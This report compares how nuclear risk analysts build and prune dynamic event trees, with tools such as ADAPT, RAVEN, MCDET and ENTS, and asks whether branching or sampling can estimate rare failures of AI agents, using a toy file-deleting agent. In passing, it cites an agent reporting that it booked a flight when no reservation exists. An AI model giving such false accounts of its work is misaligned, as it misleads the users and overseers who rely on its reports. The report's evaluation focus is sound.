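# Dynamic event trees and AI agents with open-ended actions: branching or sampling?

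## What are a dynamic event tree and an AI agent's run?

A dynamic event tree is a tree of possible accident histories that a computer simulation builds as it runs. Engineers use these trees in probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates what could fail in a complex system, what would follow and how likely each outcome is. Nuclear engineers developed much of the method because serious reactor accidents are too rare to estimate their probability by counting them.

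An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to predict text, pursues a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a command, and reading the results. Agents also fail, sometimes in rare and serious ways. Their work, too, passes through a series of points where events could have gone another way, so a tree is a natural way to picture what an agent might do. But an agent can write almost anything at each point, which makes the number of branches much harder to handle than for a reactor's relief valve, which either opens or sticks.

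### Event trees, ordinary and dynamic

An ordinary event tree is a diagram that an analyst draws before any accident is simulated. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Event tree*, the tree begins with an initiating event, which is a challenge to the plant's operation. Loss of outside electric power is a common example. The analyst then splits the tree according to whether each plant system that could respond succeeds or fails, until every sequence ends in safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. The tree usually reads from left to right, with success upward and failure downward, as in the example of a loss of outside power in *Intelligent Branching* (Denman, 2014).

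Every branch has a conditional probability, which is the chance of that outcome given everything that has already happened on the path. The probabilities at any split add up to 1. *HRA Event Tree*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, states this rule for trees of human actions. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole path, and adding the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage gives the probability of core damage.

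Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* lists two weaknesses of this method: the analyst must fix the order of events in advance, and the tree does not explicitly capture their timing. *Multiple Simulators in the ADAPT Framework* (Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir, 2016) describes a partial remedy, which is to ask nested questions, such as whether operators acted before two hours and, if not, whether they acted before three. But the analyst still has to guess which time windows matter and the order of events.

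In a severe reactor accident, the order in which parts fail can decide the outcome. In *Development and Application of the Dynamic System Doctor*, Kunsman, Dunagan and colleagues (2008) simulated a reactor that had lost all AC power. Hot gas from the overheating core weakens the thin tubes of the steam generator and two larger pipes in the cooling system, the hot leg and the surge line. If the tubes rupture first, radioactive material has a direct route past the containment building to the outside. If either large pipe ruptures first, the pressure drops and the tubes survive. With a single fixed threshold for rupture, the surge line always failed first in the case they studied. The tubes could fail first only when they let the threshold vary.

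In a dynamic event tree, a simulator determines when events happen and much of their order. Software for building such trees dates from the mid-1980s, when researchers at a European research center in Ispra, Italy, developed a method that coupled component failures to a physical model of the plant. Hakobyan, Aldemir and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic generation of accident progression event trees*, find that all the later versions have a simulator, rules for branching and stopping, and rules for assigning probabilities. Kunsman and colleagues introduced one such program, ADAPT. In their demonstration, it controlled MELCOR, a simulator of severe reactor accidents, through the following loop.

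1. MELCOR starts from the initiating event and calculates temperatures, pressures and flows forward in time.
2. The simulated plant meets a branching condition, which the analyst has written into the input. This may be a clock time or a physical value, such as the pressure at which a valve should open. MELCOR stops.
3. A restart file preserves the state of the plant at that moment.
4. ADAPT creates one branch for each alternative and assigns its conditional probability. Multiplying this by the probability of the parent branch gives the probability of the new one.
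5. Each branch restarts from the saved state with changed input, so that in one the power is back and in another the plant is still dark.
6. The loop repeats on every branch until the branch reaches its time limit or another stopping rule ends it. The analyst then sorts the end states and adds up the probabilities in each class.

Take the return of outside power as an example. From historical data, Kunsman and colleagues put the probability of recovery at 47% within one hour and 68.2% within two. At one hour the simulation stops and splits into a branch with power (47%) and a branch without it (53%). The branch without power runs on to two hours and splits again. The overall probability that power returns during that second hour is 21.2%, so the conditional probability of recovery at the second split is 0.212 / 0.53, or 0.40. Further splits follow at four, six and eight hours. Power has returned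 by eight hours with a probability of 93.28%, and the path on which it is still out has the remaining 6.72%. The probabilities of all six paths add up to 100%.

Saving the state means the tree takes less computation than running every history separately, because branches share the calculation that came before they split. As Denman points out, an uncertainty that matters only late in an accident does not require a new simulation from time zero. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ADAPT*, the method needs a simulator that can stop after chosen events and restart with altered input.

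The resulting trees vary greatly in size. The blackout demonstration produced 197 branch points and 74 complete pathways above the cutoff, the probability below which ADAPT stopped following a branch. It took 9.3 days on a cluster of eight computers, compared with 72.1 days for the same calculations in series. *A Dynamic Assessment of an Interfacing System Loss of Coolant Accident*, by Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir, describes a much larger tree, in which faulty digital controllers hold open two valves that should separate the hot, high-pressure reactor coolant from weaker pipes outside containment. That tree had 31,000 branches and 26,000 distinct sequences, and took 450 processor-days. The probabilities of the relevant end states added up to a core damage probability of 2.9 in a million, given that the controllers had failed.

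The larger study also found a hard-to-predict effect that a diagram with one "door works / door fails" split would have missed. Hydrogen production, a sign of damaged fuel, was 141 times higher on average when the pump room door burst at a water depth of four feet than when someone had left it open from the start. An open door let water spread early but also drain faster. A door that held for a while and then burst seems to have caused both early flooding in the room and late flooding across the floor, which delayed the operators' repairs.

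### An agent's run

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software normally draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An agent given the same task twice can therefore behave differently the second time.

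An AI agent turns text into action by calling tools. A tool call names an operation and gives its arguments. In an example from *Tool use with Claude*, documentation by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the agent calls a tool named get_weather with the location "San Francisco, CA" and receives the temperature and cloud cover. The model only writes a structured request. Other code carries out the operation and returns the result to the conversation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains.

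Most of the tokens in a call have no separate effect on the world. *CAPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, models the environment as advancing once per complete action rather than once per token. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on a family of models, similarly defines an action as one completion by the model, which may contain reasoning, a tool call, a message to another agent or several of these. A step is therefore one round in which the agent acts and receives a response from its environment. A run is a complete sequence of steps, which the technical literature usually calls a trajectory.

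Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the probabilities in a form that lines up closely with an event tree. The history at any step contains the task, all earlier actions and all earlier responses. The probability of the next action is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the history and on the tokens already written:

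P(action | history) = p(token 1 | history) × p(token 2 | history, token 1) × … × p(last token | history, earlier tokens)

An action of three tokens with conditional probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 thus has a probability of 0.36. The environment then responds, possibly at random, with a probability that depends on the history and the action. For a given task, the probability of the run is the product over all its steps:

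P(run) = P(action 1) × P(response 1) × P(action 2) × P(response 2) × … × P(final action)

Each factor is conditional on what came before it, and no response follows the final action because that action ends the run. The same multiplication gives the probability of a path through an event tree. In one respect, an agent is easier to analyze than a reactor. Reactor analysts have to get branch probabilities from failure records, experiments or expert judgment, while a language model computes the probability of each token as it writes. An analyst with access to those token probabilities can calculate the probability of each action exactly, though not necessarily the probability of each response.

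The written history of a run is enough to restore the language model to an earlier point, but it may not be enough to restore the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and received, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. An analyst who wants to branch from the middle of a run must therefore copy the database, the files and anything else the agent can change, along with the conversation. This is often feasible in a closed test environment but generally not on the live internet.

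### Why the tree grows so fast

Suppose an agent takes L steps and has b choices at each step. After one step there are b possible histories. Each of these splits into b more, so there are b^2 after two steps and b^L after L steps. The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. Two choices at each of five steps give 32 histories, and ten choices at each of 20 steps give 10^20.

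The formula assumes that every path splits at every step, but paths in a reactor tree seldom do. Five decision times for the return of power could produce 2^5, or 32, paths, but they produce only six because a path does not split on that question again once the power is back. Analysts also choose which uncertainties get a branch point.

An agent gets no such relief by default, because it has to choose at every step. The number of tools doesn't limit its choices either. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name and a schema that describes its parameters, but a parameter can be free text, such as a search query, an email or a program. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish with negligible probability, so the useful value of b is far smaller and has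 to be measured. But even a modest b is a problem. Ren and colleagues recorded 2,048 runs of a search agent with 16,323 steps in all, or about eight steps per run. Ten choices at each of eight steps make 100 million paths.

A dynamic event tree and an agent's run share the same mathematics but differ enormously in size. The question is whether the techniques that keep a reactor tree computable also work on an agent's tree, or whether the analyst has to sample instead of branching. Sampling means running the agent many times and estimating the failure probability from those runs.

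### A toy agent with a known answer

Methods are easier to compare on a case where the right answer is known, so the rest of this report uses a toy agent that takes exactly 20 steps. At each step it takes its usual action with probability 0.91 and each of nine unusual actions with probability 0.01. One of the nine is deleting a file. A run fails if the agent deletes a file at least three times, at any steps.

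The toy is simple enough that anyone can work out its failure probability by hand. Its environment always responds in the same way, and its choices at one step do not depend on what it did before, whereas a real agent reads its whole history before acting.

With ten actions at each of 20 steps, the tree has 10^20 paths. A computer that completed a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. The exact answer does not require the tree, because only the number of deletions matters. Each step is a deletion with probability 0.01 and something else with probability 0.99, so the number of deletions follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k deletions is the number of ways to place them among the 20 steps, written C(20, k), times the probability of each placement:

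P(k deletions) = C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k)

| Deletions in the run | Ways to place them | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8179 | no failure |
| 1 | 20 | 0.1652 | no failure |
| 2 | 190 | 0.0159 | no failure |
| 3 | 1,140 | 0.000961 | failure |
| 4 | 4,845 | 0.000041 | failure |
| 5 or more | 1,042,380 | 0.000001 | failure |

The failure probability is the sum of the last three rows:

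P(failure) = 0.000961 + 0.000041 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0010

About one run in 1,000 fails, nearly always with exactly three deletions.

The paths differ greatly in probability. The single path on which the agent takes its usual action all 20 times has a probability of 0.91^20, or about 0.15. A path with three deletions at particular steps and the usual action at the other 17 has a probability of about 2 in 10 million, and no failing path is more likely. But roughly 32% of the 10^20 paths contain three or more deletions, so counting paths without weighting them by probability would overestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

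## How do nuclear analysts keep the tree small?

Exponential growth is a familiar problem for reactor analysts. Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir, in *Conditional Tree Reduction in the ADAPT Framework*, note that finished trees commonly have tens of thousands of end states. Simulating a single history can take days, so analysts use several techniques to limit the number of branches and the work each one takes, and each technique depends on an assumption about the plant.

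### Branching only when something can go wrong

A simulator advances in small time steps, but ADAPT splits the tree only when the plant meets one of the analyst's preset conditions. For example, ADAPT adds no branches while the pressure stays below the setpoint at which a relief valve lets out steam. Once the pressure reaches the setpoint, the valve has to open and then close again, and ADAPT starts one branch in which it does so and another in which it sticks open.

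In *Conditional Reduction in the ADAPT Framework*, Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir (2016) describe this as branching "only when appropriate, and always when appropriate". The rule also keeps out branches that make no physical sense. For example, a branch for burning hydrogen appears only in histories where the damaged core has produced enough hydrogen to burn. Each split in ADAPT has two outcomes, but Denman notes that analysts can place several splits in a row to represent more outcomes. A valve that might work, stick open or stick closed takes two splits.

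Analysts who branch only at preset conditions assume that nothing important happens by chance between them. According to Hakobyan and colleagues, ADAPT models failures of active equipment, such as valves and pumps, only when that equipment is called on to operate. The tree has no branch for a pump that starts properly and breaks down an hour later unless the analyst has added a condition for it. The simulator can determine the order and timing of events, but the analyst still has to know what those events might be.

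### Simulating the shared part once

Restarting branches from a saved state spares the most work when they split late.

Suppose an accident takes 40 hours to simulate and one uncertainty has eight possible values. Eight separate simulations would take 320 hours. If the uncertainty starts to matter only after 30 hours of computing, a tree runs those 30 hours once and then runs eight continuations of 10 hours each, for a total of 110 hours. If it starts to matter after four hours, the total is 4 + 8 × 36, or 292 hours, so the tree saves only 28 hours.

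Real trees can branch early. *Recent Analysis and Capability Enhancements to the ADAPT Dynamic Event Tree Driver*, by Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir, describes a loss-of-coolant tree in which most of the branching conditions occurred in the first 1,000 seconds of an accident that the simulator was to follow for a full day. Most of the day therefore had to be simulated repeatedly.

### Replacing a range with a few values

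Many uncertain quantities in a reactor are continuous or have thousands of possible values. A tree cannot have a branch for each value, so analysts pick a few to represent the whole range.

Denman gives the example of a safety relief valve that opens and closes repeatedly until it fails. The number of cycles before failure could be almost anything, for two reasons. Engineers do not know the valve's reliability precisely, and even a valve of known reliability fails at an unpredictable moment. Denman represents each kind of uncertainty by three percentiles, which gives nine values for the number of cycles until failure:

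| Chance variation | Reliability: 83rd percentile (fails soonest) | Reliability: 50th percentile | Reliability: 17th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th percentile | 12 | 58 | 366 |
| 50th percentile | 44 | 213 | 1,200 |
| 83rd percentile | 114 | 380 | 1,986 |

The 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles lie near the middles of the three thirds of a distribution, so each can represent about a third of it. This works if the accident unfolds similarly for all the values a branch represents.

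That assumption can fail where a small change alters the outcome. Denman simulated a small reactor whose depressurization valves had failed. If the relief valve lasted more than 80 cycles, the core always survived. If it lasted between 44 and 58 cycles, the outcome depended on whether it stuck open or closed. A tree with branches only at 58 and 114 cycles would show that the outcome changes somewhere between them, but not where. Denman's remedy, similar to refining the mesh in a physical simulation, is to add values until the results stop changing, though each added value makes the tree larger.

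Hakobyan and colleagues used the same technique for the rupture of hot pipes and tubes. MELCOR calculates a damage score that rises as a part spends time at high temperature and stress. A simple model has the part rupture when the score reaches 1, but test data show a spread around that value. Hakobyan and colleagues fitted a probability curve to the spread and branched at five points on it:

| Damage score | Probability of rupture by this score |
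|---|---|
| 0.518 | 5% |
| 0.764 | 25% |
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 1.31 | 75% |
| 1.931 | 95% |

When a pipe's score reaches 0.518, ADAPT assigns a probability of 5% to the branch where the pipe ruptures and 95% to the branch where it stays intact. If the intact pipe later reaches 0.764, where the cumulative probability of rupture is 25%, the conditional probability of rupture is (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 21%.

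With these five points, the analysis gave a 0.3% probability that the steam generator tubes would rupture before the larger pipes, an outcome that had not appeared with a single fixed threshold. Hakobyan and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of percentages has no special technical basis and that using only five points causes significant error.

Fixed branch values also let ADAPT update the whole tree in seconds, without running the simulator again, when new data change the probabilities but not the values.

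### Dropping improbable branches

Most tools also let the analyst drop branches whose probability falls below a cutoff. *Discrete Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Model Development and Application* (LaChance, Cardoni and colleagues, 2012) describes this feature in ADAPT and in MCDET, a German tool that combines branching with random sampling. ADAPT tracks the probability of every branch, so an analyst can add up the probability of the dropped branches. This total, the lost probability, is the most by which the cutoff can lower the tree's estimate of the probability of core damage, a limit reached only if every dropped branch would have ended in core damage.

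Hakobyan and colleagues say that the cutoff must be low enough to have a negligible effect on the probabilities of the key events. This assumes that the dropped branches are improbable in total, not just individually. Reactor trees often have large regions where this is true. In their 2016 slides, Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir used a filter based on pressure and core damage to remove 56 of the 384 sequences in a loss-of-coolant tree. Those 56 had a combined probability of about 5 in 100 million. Jankovsky and colleagues also report a tree in which 24 of the 120 end states had a combined probability of about 2 in 100 billion.

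A time limit also ends branches, which is safe only if nothing important can happen after it. Hakobyan and colleagues stopped their simulated blackout after about 33 hours, by which time containment would have failed if power had not returned. They set the probability cutoff so that it dropped no branches, but some branches ended early because MELCOR crashed. An analyst had to examine each crash and judge how it affected the estimated probability of containment failure.

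### Merging similar histories

Two branches that lead to the same future do not both need simulating. The difficulty is to recognize them before doing the work.

The theory behind dynamic event trees offers some justification for merging branches. Nielsen (2014) explains in *Branch-and-Bound Algorithm Applied to Dynamic Event Trees and Uncertainty Quantification* that one standard formulation assumes that what a plant does next depends only on its present state. Two histories that reach exactly the same state would then have the same future, so a single branch could carry their combined probability.

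In practice, the states are similar but rarely identical. Hakobyan and colleagues warn that in a system as nonlinear as a nuclear plant, a small change in conditions can lead to vastly different consequences, so their 2008 version of ADAPT did not try to predict which scenarios would turn out alike.

In the feasibility study *Pruning of Discrete Dynamic Event Trees Using Density Peaks*, Martin, Denman and Wheeler (2016) tested a way to prune the tree. They compared accident histories using dynamic time warping, which measures how alike two series of readings are after stretching or compressing the time axis. Two accidents with the same rise and fall in pressure can then count as similar even if one unfolds more slowly. A clustering algorithm groups similar histories so the software can prune branches that add little to the results.

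Other methods group histories after the simulations have finished. Galushin and Kudinov (2015), in *Scenario Grouping and Classification Methodology for Postprocessing of Data*, observe that uncertain timing can produce a potentially unlimited number of scenarios from one initiating event. Their method sorts the scenarios in stages:

1. If a set of events always leads to the same result, whatever the order or timing, an ordinary event tree can handle it. The analyst sets these scenarios aside.
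2. If the result depends on the order of events but not on their exact timing, the analyst groups the scenarios by order.
3. For the rest, where timing matters, the software divides the range of uncertain values into a grid. It joins neighboring cells that contain the same kind of failure and uses a finer grid near the boundary between safety and failure.

Galushin and Kudinov designed the last stage so that it never discards an isolated failure as an outlier. This kind of grouping makes the results easier to understand but saves no simulation time. Understanding the results is still a substantial job. Jankovsky and colleagues report that, for a tree with 80,000 completed branches, just collecting the simulator's output took several days on a single processor.

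### Searching for the likeliest failure

Most branches in a reactor tree end safely, so an analyst who mainly wants to know how the plant is most likely to fail can try to avoid simulating those branches.

Nielsen did this with branch-and-bound, a general method for finding the best option in a large set without examining every option. Here, the "best" option is the failure with the highest probability. The software puts the waiting branches in order of probability and takes the likeliest first. Before simulating a branch, it makes two checks:

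- **Is the plant already known to be safe from here?** The software compares the plant's pressure, water level, water mass, stored energy and decay heat with those of earlier histories that recovered with the same equipment. If the new state falls within the range that was safe before, the software discards the branch.
- **Could this branch lead to a likelier failure?** A branch can only lose probability as it splits further. If it is already less probable than a failure found under the same conditions, the software discards it.

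Nielsen tested the method on a simulated blackout. The full tree had more than 1,500 nodes, and about 120 of its roughly 500 end states were failures. Branch-and-bound cut the tree to 225 nodes and the computing time from six hours to about two, on 32 processors.

The first check depends on choosing the right physical quantities. If the analyst compares too many, few branches qualify as safe and the method saves little. If the analyst leaves out an important one, the software may discard the failure the analyst is looking for. Nielsen therefore recommends testing the choice for each type of accident.

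Branch-and-bound also provides less information than a full tree. In the toy agent, 1,140 failing paths tie for likeliest, each with a probability of about 2 in 10 million. Finding one of them would show that three file deletions cause a failure. But the total probability of failure is about 5,000 times that path's probability, so the search would provide almost no information about how often the agent fails.

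### How large the trees still get

Even with these techniques, reactor trees have grown enormously. The 2016 slides by Jankovsky and colleagues quote a description from 2006 that expected "several hundreds or even thousands" of branches, and one from 2011 that put the number of scenarios in the hundreds of thousands. Sandia National Laboratories now describes ADAPT as able to handle more than a million branches. The history of Sandia's projects in Jankovsky (2019) shows a similar rise in the number of end states:

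| Accident study using ADAPT | Report dates | End states |
|---|---|---|
| Small modular reactor with unreliable valves | 2013 | 576 |
| Sodium-cooled fast reactor | 2015 and 2017 | 17,188 |
| Loss of coolant through a connected low-pressure system | 2017 | more than 1 million |

This growth is a problem because each history takes a long time to simulate. According to Denman, a typical MELCOR calculation takes one or two days and can take one or two weeks. Hakobyan and colleagues needed about 15 days on 32 processors to run about 600 scenarios.

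Jankovsky and colleagues report that at one point in a much larger loss-of-coolant study, ADAPT had identified 480,301 branches and finished 217,365 of them, but only about 200 branches had reached the end of the simulated day. Tens of thousands had not got past the first 2,000 seconds and could still split. The first 66,076 jobs took 27.5 days on a small local cluster. The same number took 4.7 days with access to up to 3,000 processor cores on Sandia's supercomputers. Storage is also a problem, since one complete tree took up 30 terabytes.

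Jankovsky and colleagues call this a combinatorial explosion, as does Nielsen. It comes from equipment failures, physical uncertainties and, in the largest trees, a limited set of operator actions. Faster computers only delay the explosion, since a few more two-way splits can use up a tenfold increase in speed.

Analysts often have to narrow the question instead. LaChance and colleagues restricted their study to blackouts partly to keep the computation manageable. They left out steam generator tube ruptures that a blackout might cause, and assumed that the main power supply would not return. Technical problems still prevented them from completing the demonstration.

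### What has to be true of the plant

The techniques work as well as they do partly because engineers know most of the important ways in which a reactor's equipment can fail. Hakobyan and colleagues modeled seven chance events, few enough for an analyst to write a branching condition for each: the rupture of three different parts of the cooling system, burning hydrogen, failure of the containment under pressure, a relief valve that does not close, and the return of power.

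Each event also has few possible outcomes. A pipe holds or ruptures, and a valve closes or sticks. When an outcome can take many values, such as the number of cycles before a valve fails, the values lie along a scale, so one value can reasonably represent its neighbors.

Between these events, physics determines what happens. Water can boil away and fuel can heat up for hours of simulated time without a branch point. A few measurements, such as pressure and water level, describe much of what matters about the plant's condition, so analysts can compare one history with another.

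Finally, analysts can often base the branch probabilities on data about components and past events. Hakobyan and colleagues took the chances of restoring power from a study of outages at US nuclear plants between 1986 and 2004, and based the spread in their rupture curve on materials tests. But Denman notes that there is very little data on when safety relief valves fail, so that example has to allow for uncertainty about the valve's reliability as well as for chance.

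Control room operators fit these conditions less well than the equipment does. An operator may skip a procedure step or act from memory instead of checking the instruments, and no pressure setpoint indicates when this will happen. LaChance and colleagues therefore connected MELCOR to a separate model of how a crew gathers information and makes decisions.

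## When do nuclear analysts sample instead of branching?

Analysts can sample a quantity that varies continuously, such as when an operator acts, instead of picking a few representative values. They draw a time at random from its probability distribution, simulate the accident with it, and repeat this many times. In plain sampling, also known as Monte Carlo simulation, the runs are independent, and the share that fail is the estimated failure probability.

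Plain sampling requires many simulations when failures are rare, because nearly all of them end safely. Nuclear analysts have therefore developed several ways to combine sampling with trees or to steer the sampling toward failure.

### Drawing the times and branching on the rest

MCDET, the German tool, uses random sampling for continuous quantities and a tree for events with a few distinct outcomes (Kloos and Peschke, 2006). Each time it draws a new set of continuous values, it builds a new tree.

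Suppose power could return at any time and each of two valves might stick. MCDET might draw a return time of 3.7 hours and then simulate all four combinations of valve outcomes. The probabilities of the failing branches add up to the failure probability for that tree, say 2%. If three draws gave 0%, 2% and 31%, the overall estimate would be their average, 11%. A real analysis needs many more draws, and the variation among the trees indicates how precise the average is.

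Random draws can fall anywhere in the range, including between an analyst's fixed values. Branching is still efficient for the valves, because every tree includes the rare case in which both stick, with the right probability. With plain sampling, that case would turn up only by chance.

MCDET can work with various plant simulators, including MELCOR, according to *MCDET*, a page by GRS, the German organization that develops the tool. A separate module simulates the operating crew's actions during the accident.

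RAVEN, software from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, has a similar "hybrid" tree but divides the uncertainties differently. In *Dynamic Event Tree Advancements and Control Logic Improvements*, Alfonsi, Rabiti and colleagues (2015) separate quantities that have a definite value analysts know only roughly, such as the friction in a plant's pipes, from matters of chance, such as the time at which power returns. RAVEN first selects values for the poorly known quantities, either at random or from a grid, and then grows a tree of chance events for each combination.

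Alfonsi and colleagues tested this on a simplified reactor that had lost power after an earthquake and a tsunami. They used four values each for pipe friction, the heat the fuel gives off after shutdown and the reactor's power level. They grew one tree for each of the 64 combinations, with about 2,100 branches and 1,600 completed histories in all, and estimated a failure probability of 0.00093. A fourth quantity with four values would have raised the number of trees to 256, so a grid grows exponentially just as a tree does. An analyst who draws values at random can choose the number of trees regardless of how many quantities are uncertain.

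RAVEN also lacks the user-set probability cutoff that most such tools have. Alfonsi and colleagues left it out because a very large tree may have no dominant paths. Every branch is then improbable, and a cutoff could remove much of the total probability.

### Aiming at the edge of failure

Simulations far from the limit surface, the boundary between safety and failure, add little information. If the core survives easily when cooling returns after ten minutes, it will also survive when cooling returns after nine.

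For example, suppose an analyst is uncertain about when cooling will return and the temperature at which the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, will fail. Each simulated accident is a point on a chart of these two quantities. Accidents with late cooling and weak cladding end in failure, and those with early cooling and strong cladding end safely. The limit surface is the boundary between them. It is a line with two quantities, a surface with three, and hard to picture with more. The failure probability is the total probability of the combinations on the failing side, so an analyst who can locate the boundary can calculate this probability.

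In *RAVEN*, Alfonsi, Rabiti and colleagues (2013) compared where a tree and plain sampling place their points on such a chart. They simulated a blackout with four uncertainties about the return of power and one about the strength of the cladding. The branching values they chose allow more than 150,000 combinations, but the tree needed only 593 branches and 290 complete histories, since an accident stops branching once cooling returns or the cladding fails. Most of the tree's points lay close to the limit surface, while the Monte Carlo points were spread evenly. The tree has this advantage because it branches on whether the cladding fails at a given temperature only when the cladding gets that hot. The comparison covers only where the points lie, not how accurately each method estimates the probability of failure.

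The adaptive version of RAVEN's tree searches for the limit surface deliberately:

1. An ordinary dynamic event tree supplies a first set of accidents, each marked safe or failed.
2. RAVEN uses them to train a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulator's result.
3. The surrogate predicts safety or failure at every point on a grid of the uncertain quantities. The estimated limit surface lies where the prediction changes.
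4. RAVEN picks the point on that surface that is farthest from all the accidents it has already simulated.
5. It finds the existing branch that can reach this point with the least extra computing, and restarts the simulator from there.
6. It adds the result to the training data and repeats the search until the estimated surface stops moving.

In the 2015 study, the adaptive search took about 1,200 branches and 630 histories, less than half as many histories as the hybrid tree. However, the hybrid test also varied the heat from the fuel, so the two tests covered slightly different problems.

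The search can also miss failures. RAVEN adds points only along the boundary that the surrogate predicts, so if the first tree missed a small pocket of failures deep inside the safe region, nothing directs the search there.

### Steering random runs

Analysts can instead keep the randomness but make dangerous accidents more likely to come up. *A Guided Simulation Methodology for Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Complex Systems* (Hu, 2005) describes SIMPRA, which Hu developed at the University of Maryland and which uses a plan to do this. The analyst describes the system's parts, what each part does and how the system can change from one state to another. A program called the planner then uses this description to generate rough scenarios that could end badly.

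Nejad, Parhizkar and Mosleh (2021), in *Simulation Based Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SIMPRA)*, describe a second program, the scheduler, which uses the plan to choose a branch at random at each branch point. The choice takes into account the branch's probability, its importance and how much simulating it should reduce uncertainty about the outcome. The results then feed back into the plan. They argue that engineering knowledge makes SIMPRA much more efficient than methods that ignore how the system works when adjusting the sampling. That depends on the quality of the knowledge, and they acknowledge that a plan may be incomplete or wrong. The scheduler therefore gives every scenario some chance of being simulated, even if it is not in the plan.

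Any method that simulates dangerous histories more often than they would occur must correct for the difference. Importance sampling does this by weighting each history by its original probability divided by its probability under the altered distribution, called the proposal. If the proposal makes a history ten times as likely, that history counts for one-tenth as much. Miqueles, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) have added importance sampling to MCDET to look for unexpected accidents in new reactor designs.

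The difficulty is finding a good proposal. A group at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, after using dynamic event trees in earlier work, turned to a faster simulator for help. *Severe Accident Scenario Uncertainty Analysis using the Dynamic Event Tree Method* (Zheng, Tamaki and colleagues, 2018) describes the earlier work. *Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Nuclear Power Plants Using Multi-Fidelity Simulations* (Zheng, Tamaki and colleagues, 2022) combines MELCOR, which is computationally demanding, with a faster surrogate model trained on MELCOR's results.

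They studied a blackout with nine random quantities, including the battery life, the time until power returned and the number of cycles before a relief valve stuck open. For each new MELCOR run, the surrogate screened about 5,000 random candidate accidents. The software fitted a proposal distribution to the candidates that the surrogate predicted would damage the core, drew the next accident from that distribution and simulated it with MELCOR. Each batch of results improved the surrogate. Only the MELCOR runs count toward the final probability, so a poor surrogate mainly wastes computing time and does not add false failures to the estimate.

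| | Plain sampling | Steered sampling |
|---|---|---|
| MELCOR runs | 20,000 | 2,060 |
| Surrogate runs | none | 9.92 million |
| Processor time | 23,900 hours | 3,110 hours |
| Probability of core damage | 0.0140 | 0.0139 |
| Likeliest sequence with core damage | 0.0125 | 0.0136 |
| Second-likeliest sequence with core damage | 0.0014 | 0.00023 |

Steering cut the processor time by 87% and gave almost the same overall probability, but the agreement is weaker for individual sequences. Steered sampling put the probability of the second most likely core-damage sequence at about a sixth of the plain-sampling figure. Plain sampling would have produced about 28 examples of that sequence in 20,000 runs, enough that chance in those runs can't explain the gap. Zheng and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to errors in estimating the weights, and consider them trivial because the total hardly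 changes. But the total is close partly because steered sampling gives a higher probability for the most likely sequence, which offsets the lower one for the second. The differences would therefore matter to an analyst who wanted to know how the core fails as well as how often.

### Drawing one branch at a time

The Exploratory Nuclear Tree Sampler (ENTS) is the closest of these methods to what an agent's tree would need. It keeps a tree structure but simulates only one randomly chosen branch at each branching point. Joseph O'Leary and Yunfei Zhao of the University of Maryland published the algorithm in *Nuclear Technology* in 2026.

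An earlier version appears in the program of the American Nuclear Society's conference *Advanced Reactor Safety (ARS)* (2024), where O'Leary and Zhao combined importance sampling with Monte Carlo tree search. This search looks for good decisions without examining every option. *Risk Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes its four stages. The software follows the existing tree to an unexplored point, adds a branch there, continues at random to the end, and then passes the final reward back to every point on the path. The visits and rewards recorded at each point guide choices in later rounds.

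ENTS uses a similar record to estimate risk. O'Leary, Das and colleagues, in *A Visualization Technique for Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a paper for a conference in July 2026, describe the procedure:

1. ENTS divides the accident into equal time steps. The state of the plant at the start of each step is a node in the tree.
2. At each node, ENTS draws one event, such as a valve failure or no failure at all. It calculates the proposal probabilities from the rewards and visits of earlier histories.
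3. The simulator advances the plant to the next step, and ENTS saves the new state.
4. The history ends when the system fails or reaches the time limit.
5. ENTS generates more histories until the estimated risk is precise enough.

The proposals favor histories that are both likely and serious, so the results need weights. Suppose a valve has a 0.001 chance of sticking in a given step and ENTS raises it to 0.05. A history in which the valve sticks gets a factor of 0.001 / 0.05, or 0.02, for that step. If the valve does not stick, the factor is 0.999 / 0.95, or about 1.05. The weight of a history is the product of the factors for all its steps. Since the proposals change as results come in, each weight must use the probabilities that applied when ENTS drew that history.

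O'Leary and colleagues apply ENTS to a standard test problem, a heated tank of water with three valves. A controller is meant to keep the water between 4 and 10 meters deep, and the water must stay below 100°C. Each valve can stick open or closed, at a rate that depends on the temperature, and a stuck valve stays stuck. At most one valve can fail in each step, so the first node has seven branches, six for the possible valve failures and one for no failure.

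The simulation covers 1,200 minutes in 40 steps of 30 minutes. ENTS generated about 5,500 different histories with about 82,000 nodes and estimated a failure probability of 0.0054. The histories share many of their early nodes. Without sharing, they could have had as many as 220,000 nodes (5,500 × 40).

Seven choices at each of 40 steps would make 7^40, or about 6 × 10^33, histories. The real number is far smaller because each valve can fail only once. Counting the ways to choose the valves, the times and the types of failure gives:

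| Valve failures in the history | Possible histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 240 |
| 2 | 18,720 |
| 3 | 474,240 |
| Total | 493,201 |

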